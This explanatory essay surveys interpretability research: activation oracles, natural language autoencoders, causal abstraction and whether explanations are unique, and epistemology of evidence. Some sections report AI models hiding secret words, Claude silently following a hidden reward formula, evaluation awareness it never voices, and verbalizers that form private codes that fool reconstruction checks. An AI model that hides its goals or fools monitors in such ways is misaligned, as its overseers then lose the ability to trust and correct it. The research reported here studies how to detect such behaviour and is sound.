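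Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but they accepted an answer in only 19.4% of cases. The rule therefore discarded about three fifths of the correct answers.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on the threshold for counting its answer as "Yes". On one test for sycophancy, an oracle that nearly always answered "No" had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" ranked the examples well, with an AUC of 0.83.

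### Does a good reconstruction make the description true?

A natural language autoencoder has a built-in test, because the reconstructor must recover the activation from the description. In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, applied a stricter version to a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, as one might replace a king's name with another king's, and measured the effect on

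r = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The cosine compares the reconstruction with the real activation, and the floor is the average cosine with unrelated activations. The original descriptions scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of the changes to them lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing a description had little effect on the reconstruction, while masking its content words ruined it. The score therefore depended on the general subject of the text and hardly at all on the details.

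The 2.1% is a lower bound, since the test misses a lot. In a related check, when the activations did encode a topic, Dingeto recovered it only 28% of the time. But probes were about three times less accurate at recovering specific facts than the general subject. Many of the details were therefore probably not in the activations for the verbalizer to read.

The verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose facts were known exactly. In all five standard runs, reconstruction came to depend on false statements. A verbalizer might write "lamp" whenever the price was high, and the reconstructor would learn what "lamp" stood for. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not been trained on this verbalizer's output, true statements still affected reconstruction, but the share of coded statements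 that did so fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But translation would leave Dingeto's kind of code intact, since "lamp" would become "lampe", so swapping the reconstructor is the better test.

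### Acting on the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the rabbit affected Claude's couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two activations as a steering direction. When they added it at the line break, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5.

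Steering with a text about mice may only make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, odd answers increased more than they did with a random direction. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels showed that a random direction is a weak control, and an unrelated edit to the same description would be a stronger one. Claude's tendency to give even numbers was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

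Anthropic particularly wants to know when a model represents a situation as a test without writing that it is one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions of the model's activations referred to a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of test prompts. In 7 of those 10 sets, Claude never mentioned a test in its answers. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of transcripts flagged.

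A verbalizer that only reconstructed the prompt could produce the same pattern, because test prompts often look like tests. Steering provides better evidence because it changes the activations while the prompts stay the same. Adding a direction associated with testing made the descriptions mention tests more often, and subtracting it made them mention tests less often. So the verbalizer responds to this direction, at least when researchers add or subtract it.

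### Oracles with blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the model being audited can make the oracle worse at finding what that model hides. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it, and then trained an oracle on each version's activations. The oracles differed only in which model had supplied the activations.

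| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The first oracle still did well when the subject wrote uninformative text, so its success did not come only from solving the hints. All the oracles did worse, and differed less from one another, when the subjects had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

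Each oracle's blind spot is specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a subject hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the leaf model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. A plausible explanation is that the secret word leaves a trace in most of the training activations but is almost never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

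Bersia and Gaintseva found that linear probes could detect a secret word that the oracle did not report. The probes, fitted to the oracle's own activations at layer 33, identified the word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. But when the researchers used the oracle's own output step to convert the same activations directly into word scores, the secret word often ranked low. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 raised the word's probability the most. So the information had reached the oracle, but training had changed how the oracle used it.

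They also fitted probes to the subjects' activations, with nearly perfect results. The 94% from the first oracle is better evidence that the activations contained the word in readable form, because the probes were trained and tested on examples from the same altered models and could succeed by recognising the model instead of the word. Sampling several answers from an oracle would not reliably expose a blind spot, since the affected oracles were often confident in a wrong word.

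### Training the subject to be readable

Dingeto proposes to change the subject model instead of the describer. One obvious method, training the subject to move its activations closer to their reconstructions, destroys information. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the reconstructor recovers only (3, 0). Moving the activation towards its reconstruction shrinks the second number to zero and erases whatever it encoded. In Dingeto's experiments, information was lost at every training strength tested, although the model predicted text as well as before. Newly trained probes also failed to recover the information, so it had disappeared rather than moved. Training against a fixed probe fails for a different reason: the probe becomes inaccurate as the model changes.

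Dingeto's method, RECAP, trains small linear predictors together with the subject. They read its activations and predict facts chosen in advance, such as which words from a list have occurred in the text. The subject minimises

loss = text prediction loss + w × predictors' loss

where w sets how much readability counts. The targets come from outside the model, so it cannot satisfy them by discarding information.

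In the artificial scenes, new probes could then decode the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The text prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words, new probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, and the loss rose by an estimated 0.010 nats. With 512 words, the predictors at first did well by always predicting "absent", because most words are absent from most texts, and new probes could decode nothing. Giving rare and common cases equal weight solved this, but the increase in loss grew to between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

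A new verbalizer for Pythia stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, so the main benefit is that probes can check its claims. Dingeto tested this with an adversary that inserted false claims, then edited the description to keep the reconstruction score high, which removed about 87% of the penalty for those claims. A probe on the RECAP model still detected them with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the ordinary model.

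This protection covers only facts that somebody chose and could label during training. An unstated plan would be harder to label than words in the input, which anyone can check against the text. RECAP also doesn't ensure that the model uses the information it makes decodable, since the predictors could read a copy that the model's later layers don't use.

### Anthropic's position in December 2026

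Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from a full account of how networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is concern that models will increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Investigations of unwanted behaviour also often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

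Descriptions of activations can provide leads for an investigation, even when some of their details are false. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw that the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suspected that the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They searched the data and found such pairs.

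## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

To show that a network follows a specific algorithm, researchers must show that the algorithm fits the evidence and that rival algorithms do not. In networks small enough to check every candidate, many rivals also fit the evidence.

### Identifiability

Suppose a scale shows that two suitcases together weigh 30 kilograms. They might weigh 10 and 20, or 15 and 15, and weighing them together more precisely won't settle it. Weighing one of them alone would. Statisticians call a model identifiable if its observations can settle such questions. Write θ for the unknown quantities (here, the two weights) and P_θ for the distribution of observations they would produce. The model is identifiable if

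θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

In words, different answers always lead to different observations, so enough data would reveal the right one.

The dead-salmon paper by Méloux and colleagues applies the idea of identifiability to interpretability. A researcher must specify which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher decided in advance to ignore. Whether an explanation is unique therefore depends on the questions as well as the network.

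### Matching an algorithm to a network

The usual standard for claims about algorithms is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for the field. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two translations. The first, τ, turns the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

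τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. It makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm.

Researchers run the network and the algorithm on the same two inputs. In the network, they copy the activations of the part that supposedly holds a variable from one run into the other, and in the algorithm they copy the variable itself. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same answer.

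Here is a small example in which two algorithms both reach an IIA of 100%. The inputs A and B are each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if they differ (the XOR function). Algorithm 1 computes "A or B" and "A and B", and answers 1 if the former is true and the latter is false. Algorithm 2 computes "A and not B", and answers 1 if that is true or if B is 1 and A is 0. The network has four hidden numbers, and it answers 1 if y = o − t + n − n′ is at least 1:

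| A, B | o (A or B) | t (A and B) | n (A and not B) | n′ (same as n) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test Algorithm 1, we can patch t from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). Then y = 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, and Algorithm 1 also outputs 0, because "A and B" is now true. To test Algorithm 2, we can patch n from the run on (1, 0) into the run on (1, 1). Then y = 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, and Algorithm 2 also outputs 1. For both algorithms, the outputs also match on every other pair of inputs.

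But n and n′ cancel in every ordinary run, so the network would give the same answers without them. Algorithm 2 describes a pathway that affects the answer only during patching, like the dormant pathway in the tiny network of Makelov and colleagues. We can show this by patching n and n′ together, which never changes the answer. The standard test doesn't require patching both, because Algorithm 2 assigns no role to n′.

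### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched systematically for incompatible explanations that pass the same tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tried both usual ways of explaining the network.

One search for explanations started with circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. It removed everything outside each candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit that did, it then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates whose values matched the activations. The other search started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

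| Question | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two they tested |
| Where are the algorithm's variables? | 159 placements, for the two algorithms together |

They then repeated the search on many networks. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, probably because the network then had less spare capacity.

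The largest counts come from the weaker test, which only requires a circuit interpretation to match the activations in ordinary runs. Networks with three neurons per hidden layer had on average about 107,000 circuit interpretations that passed it, but only 2.7 algorithms and 9.9 placements that passed the test with interventions. In one listed pair of circuit interpretations, the final gate is "not X" in one and "Y and not X" in the other. The two gates give different outputs only when X and Y are both 0, which no input to that network produces.

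Some of the algorithms are also more similar than they look. In one example network, four of 56 candidate formulas passed. One was "not (A and B), and (A or B)", and another was "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Both use the same neurons, and the second formula is the first with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped for both intermediate variables. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so the four amount to two different algorithms. The explanation is still not unique, but two is far fewer than 107,000.

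Researchers can't search larger networks exhaustively, but they can still look for counterexamples. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures that implement the same function in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. As the title suggests, a network can have several circuits without having several algorithms.

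*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Modular addition is a simple case of this task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reconciled the two explanations and checked its own with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove how accurate the network is. According to Lan and colleagues, both earlier explanations were partly correct, but differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

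### Any algorithm fits if the map is complicated enough

In the examples so far, each variable corresponded to particular neurons. Information in real networks is often spread over many neurons, so researchers recode a layer's activations with an alignment map φ, patch some of the new coordinates, and convert the result back with the inverse of φ. In distributed alignment search, φ is a learned rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be so simple.

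Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text, because every text is a finite string.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
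3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm that solves the same task and fits into the network.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. By the first assumption, ordinary runs produce only a countable set of activations at each layer, meaning they could be numbered. Because the real numbers are uncountable, the proof can recode these activations so that no two share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, and the input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

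Patching mixes coordinates from different runs, which creates combinations that no input produces. The inverse of φ has to convert each combination into an activation, but ordinary runs don't constrain which one. If the algorithm's output is now "Juana", the inverse can map the combination to any unused activation that makes the network output "Juana". There are always enough unused activations, because the combinations are countable and the activations that lead to a given answer are uncountable. The intervention therefore always has the predicted effect, but only because φ was built to produce it.

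Similar "triviality arguments" in philosophy go back decades. As Geiger and colleagues recount, under early theories, a physical system runs a program if some mapping from its states to the program's states preserves the transitions. Because of the triviality arguments, many philosophers concluded that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible neural network as the map, the IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task and so violate the fifth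 assumption. The map must therefore have supplied the missing ability.

Learning a map did not always work. In a different task, comparing pairs of vectors, one valid algorithm stayed at an IIA of about 50%, no better than guessing. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but when trained on 1.28 million, it never got above 55% even on those examples. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and this result suggests how much such a map would have to memorise.

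### Restricting the map

The most direct response is to allow only simple maps. In the experiment with names, linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and during training their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

But requiring linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some recurrent networks don't. If a linear map fails, the network may not follow the algorithm, or it may just store the variables non-linearly. A more flexible map may succeed only because it performed the computation itself, a problem that also came up in the debate about flexible probes. Even linear maps may have learned part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

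Linear maps also rarely give a perfect result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, although explanations can be partly right. It suggests using distances between activations to measure how close an explanation comes to being right.

Restricting the map addresses the problem Sutter and colleagues raise better than the one Méloux and colleagues raise. Algorithm 2 passed with the simplest possible map, which reads one hidden number directly, and the circuit interpretations in the XOR networks only needed thresholds on single neurons. In these cases, incompatible explanations still pass because the network has redundant parts or because the test checks too little. A better remedy is to require that an explanation account for the parts it leaves out, as Méloux and colleagues suggest. Algorithm 2 would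 fail this requirement because it has to ignore n′, which affects the answer whenever someone patches n.

### Preferring the shorter explanation

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation among those that passed the tests in their experiments. They also doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

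Choosing the simpler explanation can even mean choosing the wrong one. Algorithms 1 and 2 both need three logical operations if "and not" counts as one. But Algorithm 2 assigns a role to only one hidden number, while Algorithm 1 needs two, so someone who prefers sparse explanations would choose Algorithm 2, which describes a dormant pathway. Short explanations are easier to understand and test, but training rewards correct answers, so the resulting network doesn't necessarily use the shortest method.

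### When several explanations are harmless

Several explanations can be true at once if they describe a network at different levels of detail. For example, "the network checks whether A and B differ" is compatible with "it computes 'A or B' and 'A and B' and combines them", because the second describes how the network performs the check. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases from their definition of incompatible explanations by keeping the explanatory goal and the kind of simplification fixed. Differences in level therefore don't account for the incompatible explanations they found, although some of these turned out to be relabellings.

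In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out exactly which recodings preserve every causal abstraction built on blocks of coordinates, when each concept has its own block. One can recode the coordinates within a block in any reversible way and move coordinates to new positions, as long as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other recoding breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

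Their example of a harmful recoding has two concepts, each stored in one binary number, x₁ and x₂. The new code stores y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. No information is lost, but recovering the first concept requires both new numbers. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of writing a 0 in one place, so the value to write depends on the current state. By this criterion, two studies can harmlessly report different axes inside the same two-dimensional block for "harmful request". But if one study's direction mixes in part of the block for "the user is angry", the two studies may disagree about what an edit does.

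When a network has redundant circuits, whether two explanations are compatible depends on what is claimed about each circuit. If the network computes the same thing in two places and either is enough, a circuit containing just one of them reproduces every answer. Both explanations are right if each circuit is claimed only to be sufficient. If each is claimed to be indispensable, the explanations still make the same predictions about inputs but different ones about the effects of damage.

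### Asking only for prediction and control

A pragmatist may not mind having several explanations if they all predict the network's behaviour and help to control it. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu, Geiger and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly in this way. This is reasonable for some purposes. For example, setting n to 1 makes the XOR network answer 1 on every input, whether or not n matters in ordinary runs.

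However, explanations that predict equally well on the inputs tested so far can disagree about new ones. A network that computes "A or B" gives the same answers as one that computes XOR on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and differs only on (1, 1). A researcher whose data never include (1, 1) could accept the wrong explanation and mispredict the network's answer on that input. The same problem applies to the rival readings of the harm direction, "this request would do harm" and "this request contains alarming words".

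Testing on new inputs also helps against overly flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their maps on separate sets of names, even the flexible map failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. These results support the view of Geiger and colleagues that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which mappings to accept. But they don't show that the algorithm is unique, since another might have passed the same test.

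Predictions about a changed network are harder still. Because n and n′ cancel, further training that penalises large weights could remove both without changing the network's answers on ordinary inputs. Setting n to 1 would then no longer work, and Algorithm 2 would fail the patching test it had passed before.

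## Must interpretability rest on evidence that cannot be doubted?

When incompatible explanations pass the same tests, researchers may look for evidence that could settle the dispute and needs no support of its own. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether knowledge must rest on such evidence. The argument matters here because researchers can record a network's activations exactly.

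### The regress argument

Suppose a researcher claims that a chat model represents harmfulness, citing a probe's high AUC as evidence. The AUC is good evidence only if the labels on the prompts are right, and the labels are trustworthy only if the annotators judged well. Foundationalists hold that a chain of reasons like this must end in basic beliefs, whose support does not come from other beliefs.

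The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the argument that if any belief is justified, some beliefs are justified without inference. An inference cannot justify its conclusion if the premise is unjustified. For example, someone who only has a hunch that Fred has cancer has no good reason to conclude from it that he will die soon. If every belief needed support from another, justifying even one would take an infinite chain of reasoning, which no finite person can complete. Circular reasoning doesn't help either, because a belief cannot be a premise in its own support.

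That conclusion is conditional, so a radical sceptic can accept every step of the argument and decide that no belief is justified. Infinitists deny that the regress is a problem, because a person can have infinitely many justified beliefs (2 is greater than 1, 3 is greater than 1, and so on).

A more controversial version adds that one needs reason to believe the premise makes the conclusion likely. Someone who predicts that a person will die young because the "lifeline" on their palm is short may be right about the line but has no reason to connect it with lifespan. Similarly, the researcher would need a reason to think that a high AUC is a sign of representation.

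In the strictest form of foundationalism, basic beliefs must be beyond doubt, as Descartes wanted. Very few beliefs qualify other than "I exist" and perhaps "I am experiencing this", where "this" refers directly to the experience. But the second belief leaves open what kind of experience it is, so it is hard to justify other beliefs with it. Modest foundationalists accept basic beliefs that may turn out to be wrong. For example, a person can be justified in believing that they feel a mild pain when it is really an itch.

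The regress argument gives no reason to prefer the strict form of foundationalism. In a version that BonJour (1978) quotes, basic beliefs need not be self-evident, as long as their justification does not come from other beliefs. Anyone who thinks interpretability must rest on evidence that cannot be doubted therefore needs another argument.

### Raw data need interpretation

The philosopher Mariam Thalos observes that scientists often treat their evidence as separate from theory, and possibly prior to it. The best-known attack on this idea is *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), in which Wilfrid Sellars criticised what he called the Myth of the Given. According to one form of the myth, we can know some facts without inferring them and without knowing anything else, and all other claims are ultimately judged against these facts.

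Sellars argues that the report "This is green" expresses knowledge only if it is a reliable sign of something green in standard conditions and the speaker knows that it is. The speaker must therefore already know a general fact of the form "X is a reliable symptom of Y". This seems to start a new regress, because people learn such general facts from earlier observations. Sellars replies that the speaker must now be able to cite those earlier occasions as evidence, but need not have had observational knowledge at the time. For example, a child may say "green" when seeing green things long before the word expresses knowledge.

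BonJour later turned this into a dilemma. If being aware of an experience involves classifying it, the classification could be wrong and needs justification. If it doesn't, the awareness cannot support one belief over another. Some foundationalists reply that a person can be directly aware of a fact, of a thought about it, and of the match between the two. Even if this reply works for pains and colours, it doesn't help with neural networks, because researchers have no direct awareness of what an activation represents.

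The dilemma applies to a recording of a network's activations. "The 212th number at layer 16 is 3.7" reports a measurement without classifying it further, and by itself it is not evidence about harm. "The harm direction is active" is evidence about harm only if we already have reason to believe that the direction stands for harm.

Sellars thought that general claims and observation reports rest on each other in different respects, but he did not conclude that knowledge has no foundation at all. He thought science was rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

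### Mutual support instead of a base

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that support one another, rather than by a chain of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three beliefs about a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None follows logically from the other two, but each is more likely if the others are true. Coherentists need not endorse circular reasoning. In BonJour's 1985 theory, justification belongs primarily to the system as a whole, and each belief is justified by being part of it.

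One classic objection is that a coherent system can still be isolated from the world. The verbalizers and reconstructors in Dingeto's experiments came close to this when their private code let them agree on a "lamp" that was not in the scene.

Another objection is that a rival system could be just as coherent. If coherence were enough, we would be justified in believing both systems, even though they contradict each other. This worry is not only theoretical, because the small XOR networks have many valid but incompatible explanations.

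Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. The philosopher C. I. Lewis, for instance, held that coherence can strengthen reports that already have some credibility but cannot create credibility from nothing. His view is a weak form of foundationalism, and it differs little in practice from a modest foundationalism that lets beliefs support each other. Interpretability researchers can adopt either view, but they must then decide which observations deserve some initial trust, and how much.

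### Four candidates for a base

Recorded activations and weights are the interpretability evidence closest to being beyond doubt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. The recordings can still be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a bug that records the wrong layer. This near-certainty holds for naturally trained models as well as toy networks, but it covers only the numbers. "This activation is (5, 5)" supports about as few further conclusions as "I am experiencing this". Choosing what to record also takes assumptions, for example that the last token is where the model stores its answer. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes the same point about science in general, where theory influences what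 researchers investigate and measure.

Interventions offer a different kind of certainty, because we know that an edit changed the output in a particular run and can repeat the run to check. To conclude that the network uses information about harm, we have to assume that the edit changed this information and little else, that it worked through the network's ordinary mechanism, and that the tested prompts are typical. Scrambled labels and hidden pathways have shown how the first two assumptions can fail. Lee and colleagues add that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs. Researchers can intervene directly on a naturally trained model instead of extrapolating from another network, but they still have to extrapolate from edited runs to ordinary ones.

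A third option is to study networks whose algorithm is known because researchers chose the weights by hand or used a compiler such as Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know less about a network they have trained to have a secret or a habit, because they chose what it should learn but not how it stores or uses it. Even complete knowledge of the design doesn't rule out other descriptions, as the second algorithm for the XOR network with four hidden numbers showed.

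Testing a method on a network with a known algorithm can expose the method's weaknesses, but a method that passes will work on a naturally trained model only if the two networks are alike in the ways that matter, which is hard to establish. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, for example, a sparse autoencoder found nearly all the true features when they were equally common but missed more than half when some were rare.

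The last candidate is successful prediction. We can be sure that a particular prediction came true, but to count this in favour of an explanation, we have to assume that rival explanations would have predicted something else. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose a gender for "doctor". Suppose a certain neuron makes it choose the masculine, and suppose that in the available data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. "The neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" then predict the same activation on every sentence, so even thousands of correct predictions can't show which explanation is right, though one sentence about a man who is not a doctor might.

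Researchers can test an explanation's predictions on the model they care about, but success on some inputs doesn't guarantee success on others. A failed prediction may mean that the explanation is wrong, but it may also mean that the probe misread the activations or that someone mislabelled the prompt.

None of the four candidates satisfies a strict foundationalist. The recorded numbers are nearly certain but don't establish any claim about content, and the other three support such claims only under assumptions that can fail. A modest foundationalist can accept all four, trusting each by default until there is a specific reason to doubt it.

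### How thermometers improved without a reliable standard

The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) that science can start from an imperfect standard and use the results to correct it. He calls this epistemic iteration, and his main example is the thermometer.

*Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) summarises the early stages of thermometry. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids tend to expand when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show whether a fluid has expanded but have no numbered scale. Thermoscope readings then turned out to conflict with touch in some cases, even though touch had been the reason to trust them. Caves, for example, feel warmer in winter than in summer, but thermoscopes showed the opposite. People trusted the thermoscope over touch because its readings were more regular across observers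 and occasions.

A thermometer adds numbers. One marks the fluid's height in freezing and in boiling water, calls these 0 and 100, and divides the distance evenly. This assumes that the fluid expands evenly as the temperature rises. Checking the assumption requires knowing the temperature in between, for which one would need a thermometer that already worked. The notes for NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lectures reproduce figures from Chang's book that show how much the choice of fluid matters:

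| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three instruments agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers marked them to agree there. Networks with a known algorithm are a little like these two fixed points, because interpretability methods that agree on them may still disagree about every other network.

In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault identified bad thermometers without knowing the true temperature by comparing thermometers of the same type with one another. If two of them give different readings in the same bath, at least one is wrong. Agreement proves less, because two instruments can share an error.

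Another set of notes for NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lectures describes a problem that Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit faced when he measured the temperature of mixed fluids. The mixing vessel's own temperature affected the result. Ideally, the vessel would start at the mixture's temperature, but that was what he was trying to measure. Chang's solution is to start with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeat.

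Suppose two litres of water at 20 degrees and one litre at 80 would settle at 40 degrees without a vessel, and the vessel takes as much heat to warm as a quarter of the water. It starts at 50 degrees, so the mixture settles at

(40 + 0.25 × 50) / 1.25 = 42

With the vessel at 42, the next mixture settles at 40.4, and the one after that at 40.08. Each round removes four fifths of the error, although none of the measurements was correct.

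Such procedures don't always work. Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations, also corrects a guess step by step, replacing x with x − f(x)/f′(x), where f′ is the slope of f. For f(x) = x³ − 2x + 2, a first guess of 0 leads to 1, and 1 leads back to 0, so the method alternates between them forever. Repeated correction therefore doesn't guarantee success, and one has to check that the results are settling down.

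Chang judges progress by whether a new practice improves on the old one in qualities such as consistency, precision and scope. He doesn't judge it by closeness to the truth, because nobody can compare a reading with a temperature known independently of all instruments. Isaac accepts the history but draws a more realist conclusion from it. He argues that if procedures that rest on different theories arrive at the same precise number, the number corresponds to something stable in the world.

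### When a probe corrects its own labels

The same process can improve a harm probe. Suppose annotators label 1,000 requests as harmful or harmless. Researchers fit a probe to 900 of them, score the other 100, and repeat with a different 100 held out each time, until every request has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it. The probe and the label disagree on 60 requests. The researchers reread these and find that 35 labels are wrong, including one on a chemistry question whose dangerous part the annotator overlooked. In the other 25 cases the probe is wrong, such as when it classifies a question about killing a Python process as harmful. The researchers correct the 35 labels, clarify the instructions to annotators, add more harmless requests with alarming words, and fit a new probe.

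The original labels were good enough to train a probe that could be used to find some of their own faults. Chang makes a similar point about his scratched glasses, which let him see the scratches on them. Similarly, a dictionary entry led Kantamneni and colleagues to the telltale punctuation in their own data.

People's judgments remain part of the process, but that is not an objection. Barwich and Chang argue in *Sensory Measurements* that measurements made with the human senses also improve through epistemic iteration. But the parallel with the thermometer is weak in other ways.

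The fluid in a thermoscope expands regardless of how hot or cold anyone feels, but a probe is trained on the same labels it is supposed to correct. If the annotators' mistakes are random, the probe can average them out, and its disagreements with the labels can reveal them. But if annotators consistently mark questions about drug doses as harmful, the probe will learn to do the same, so comparing it with the labels won't reveal the mistake.

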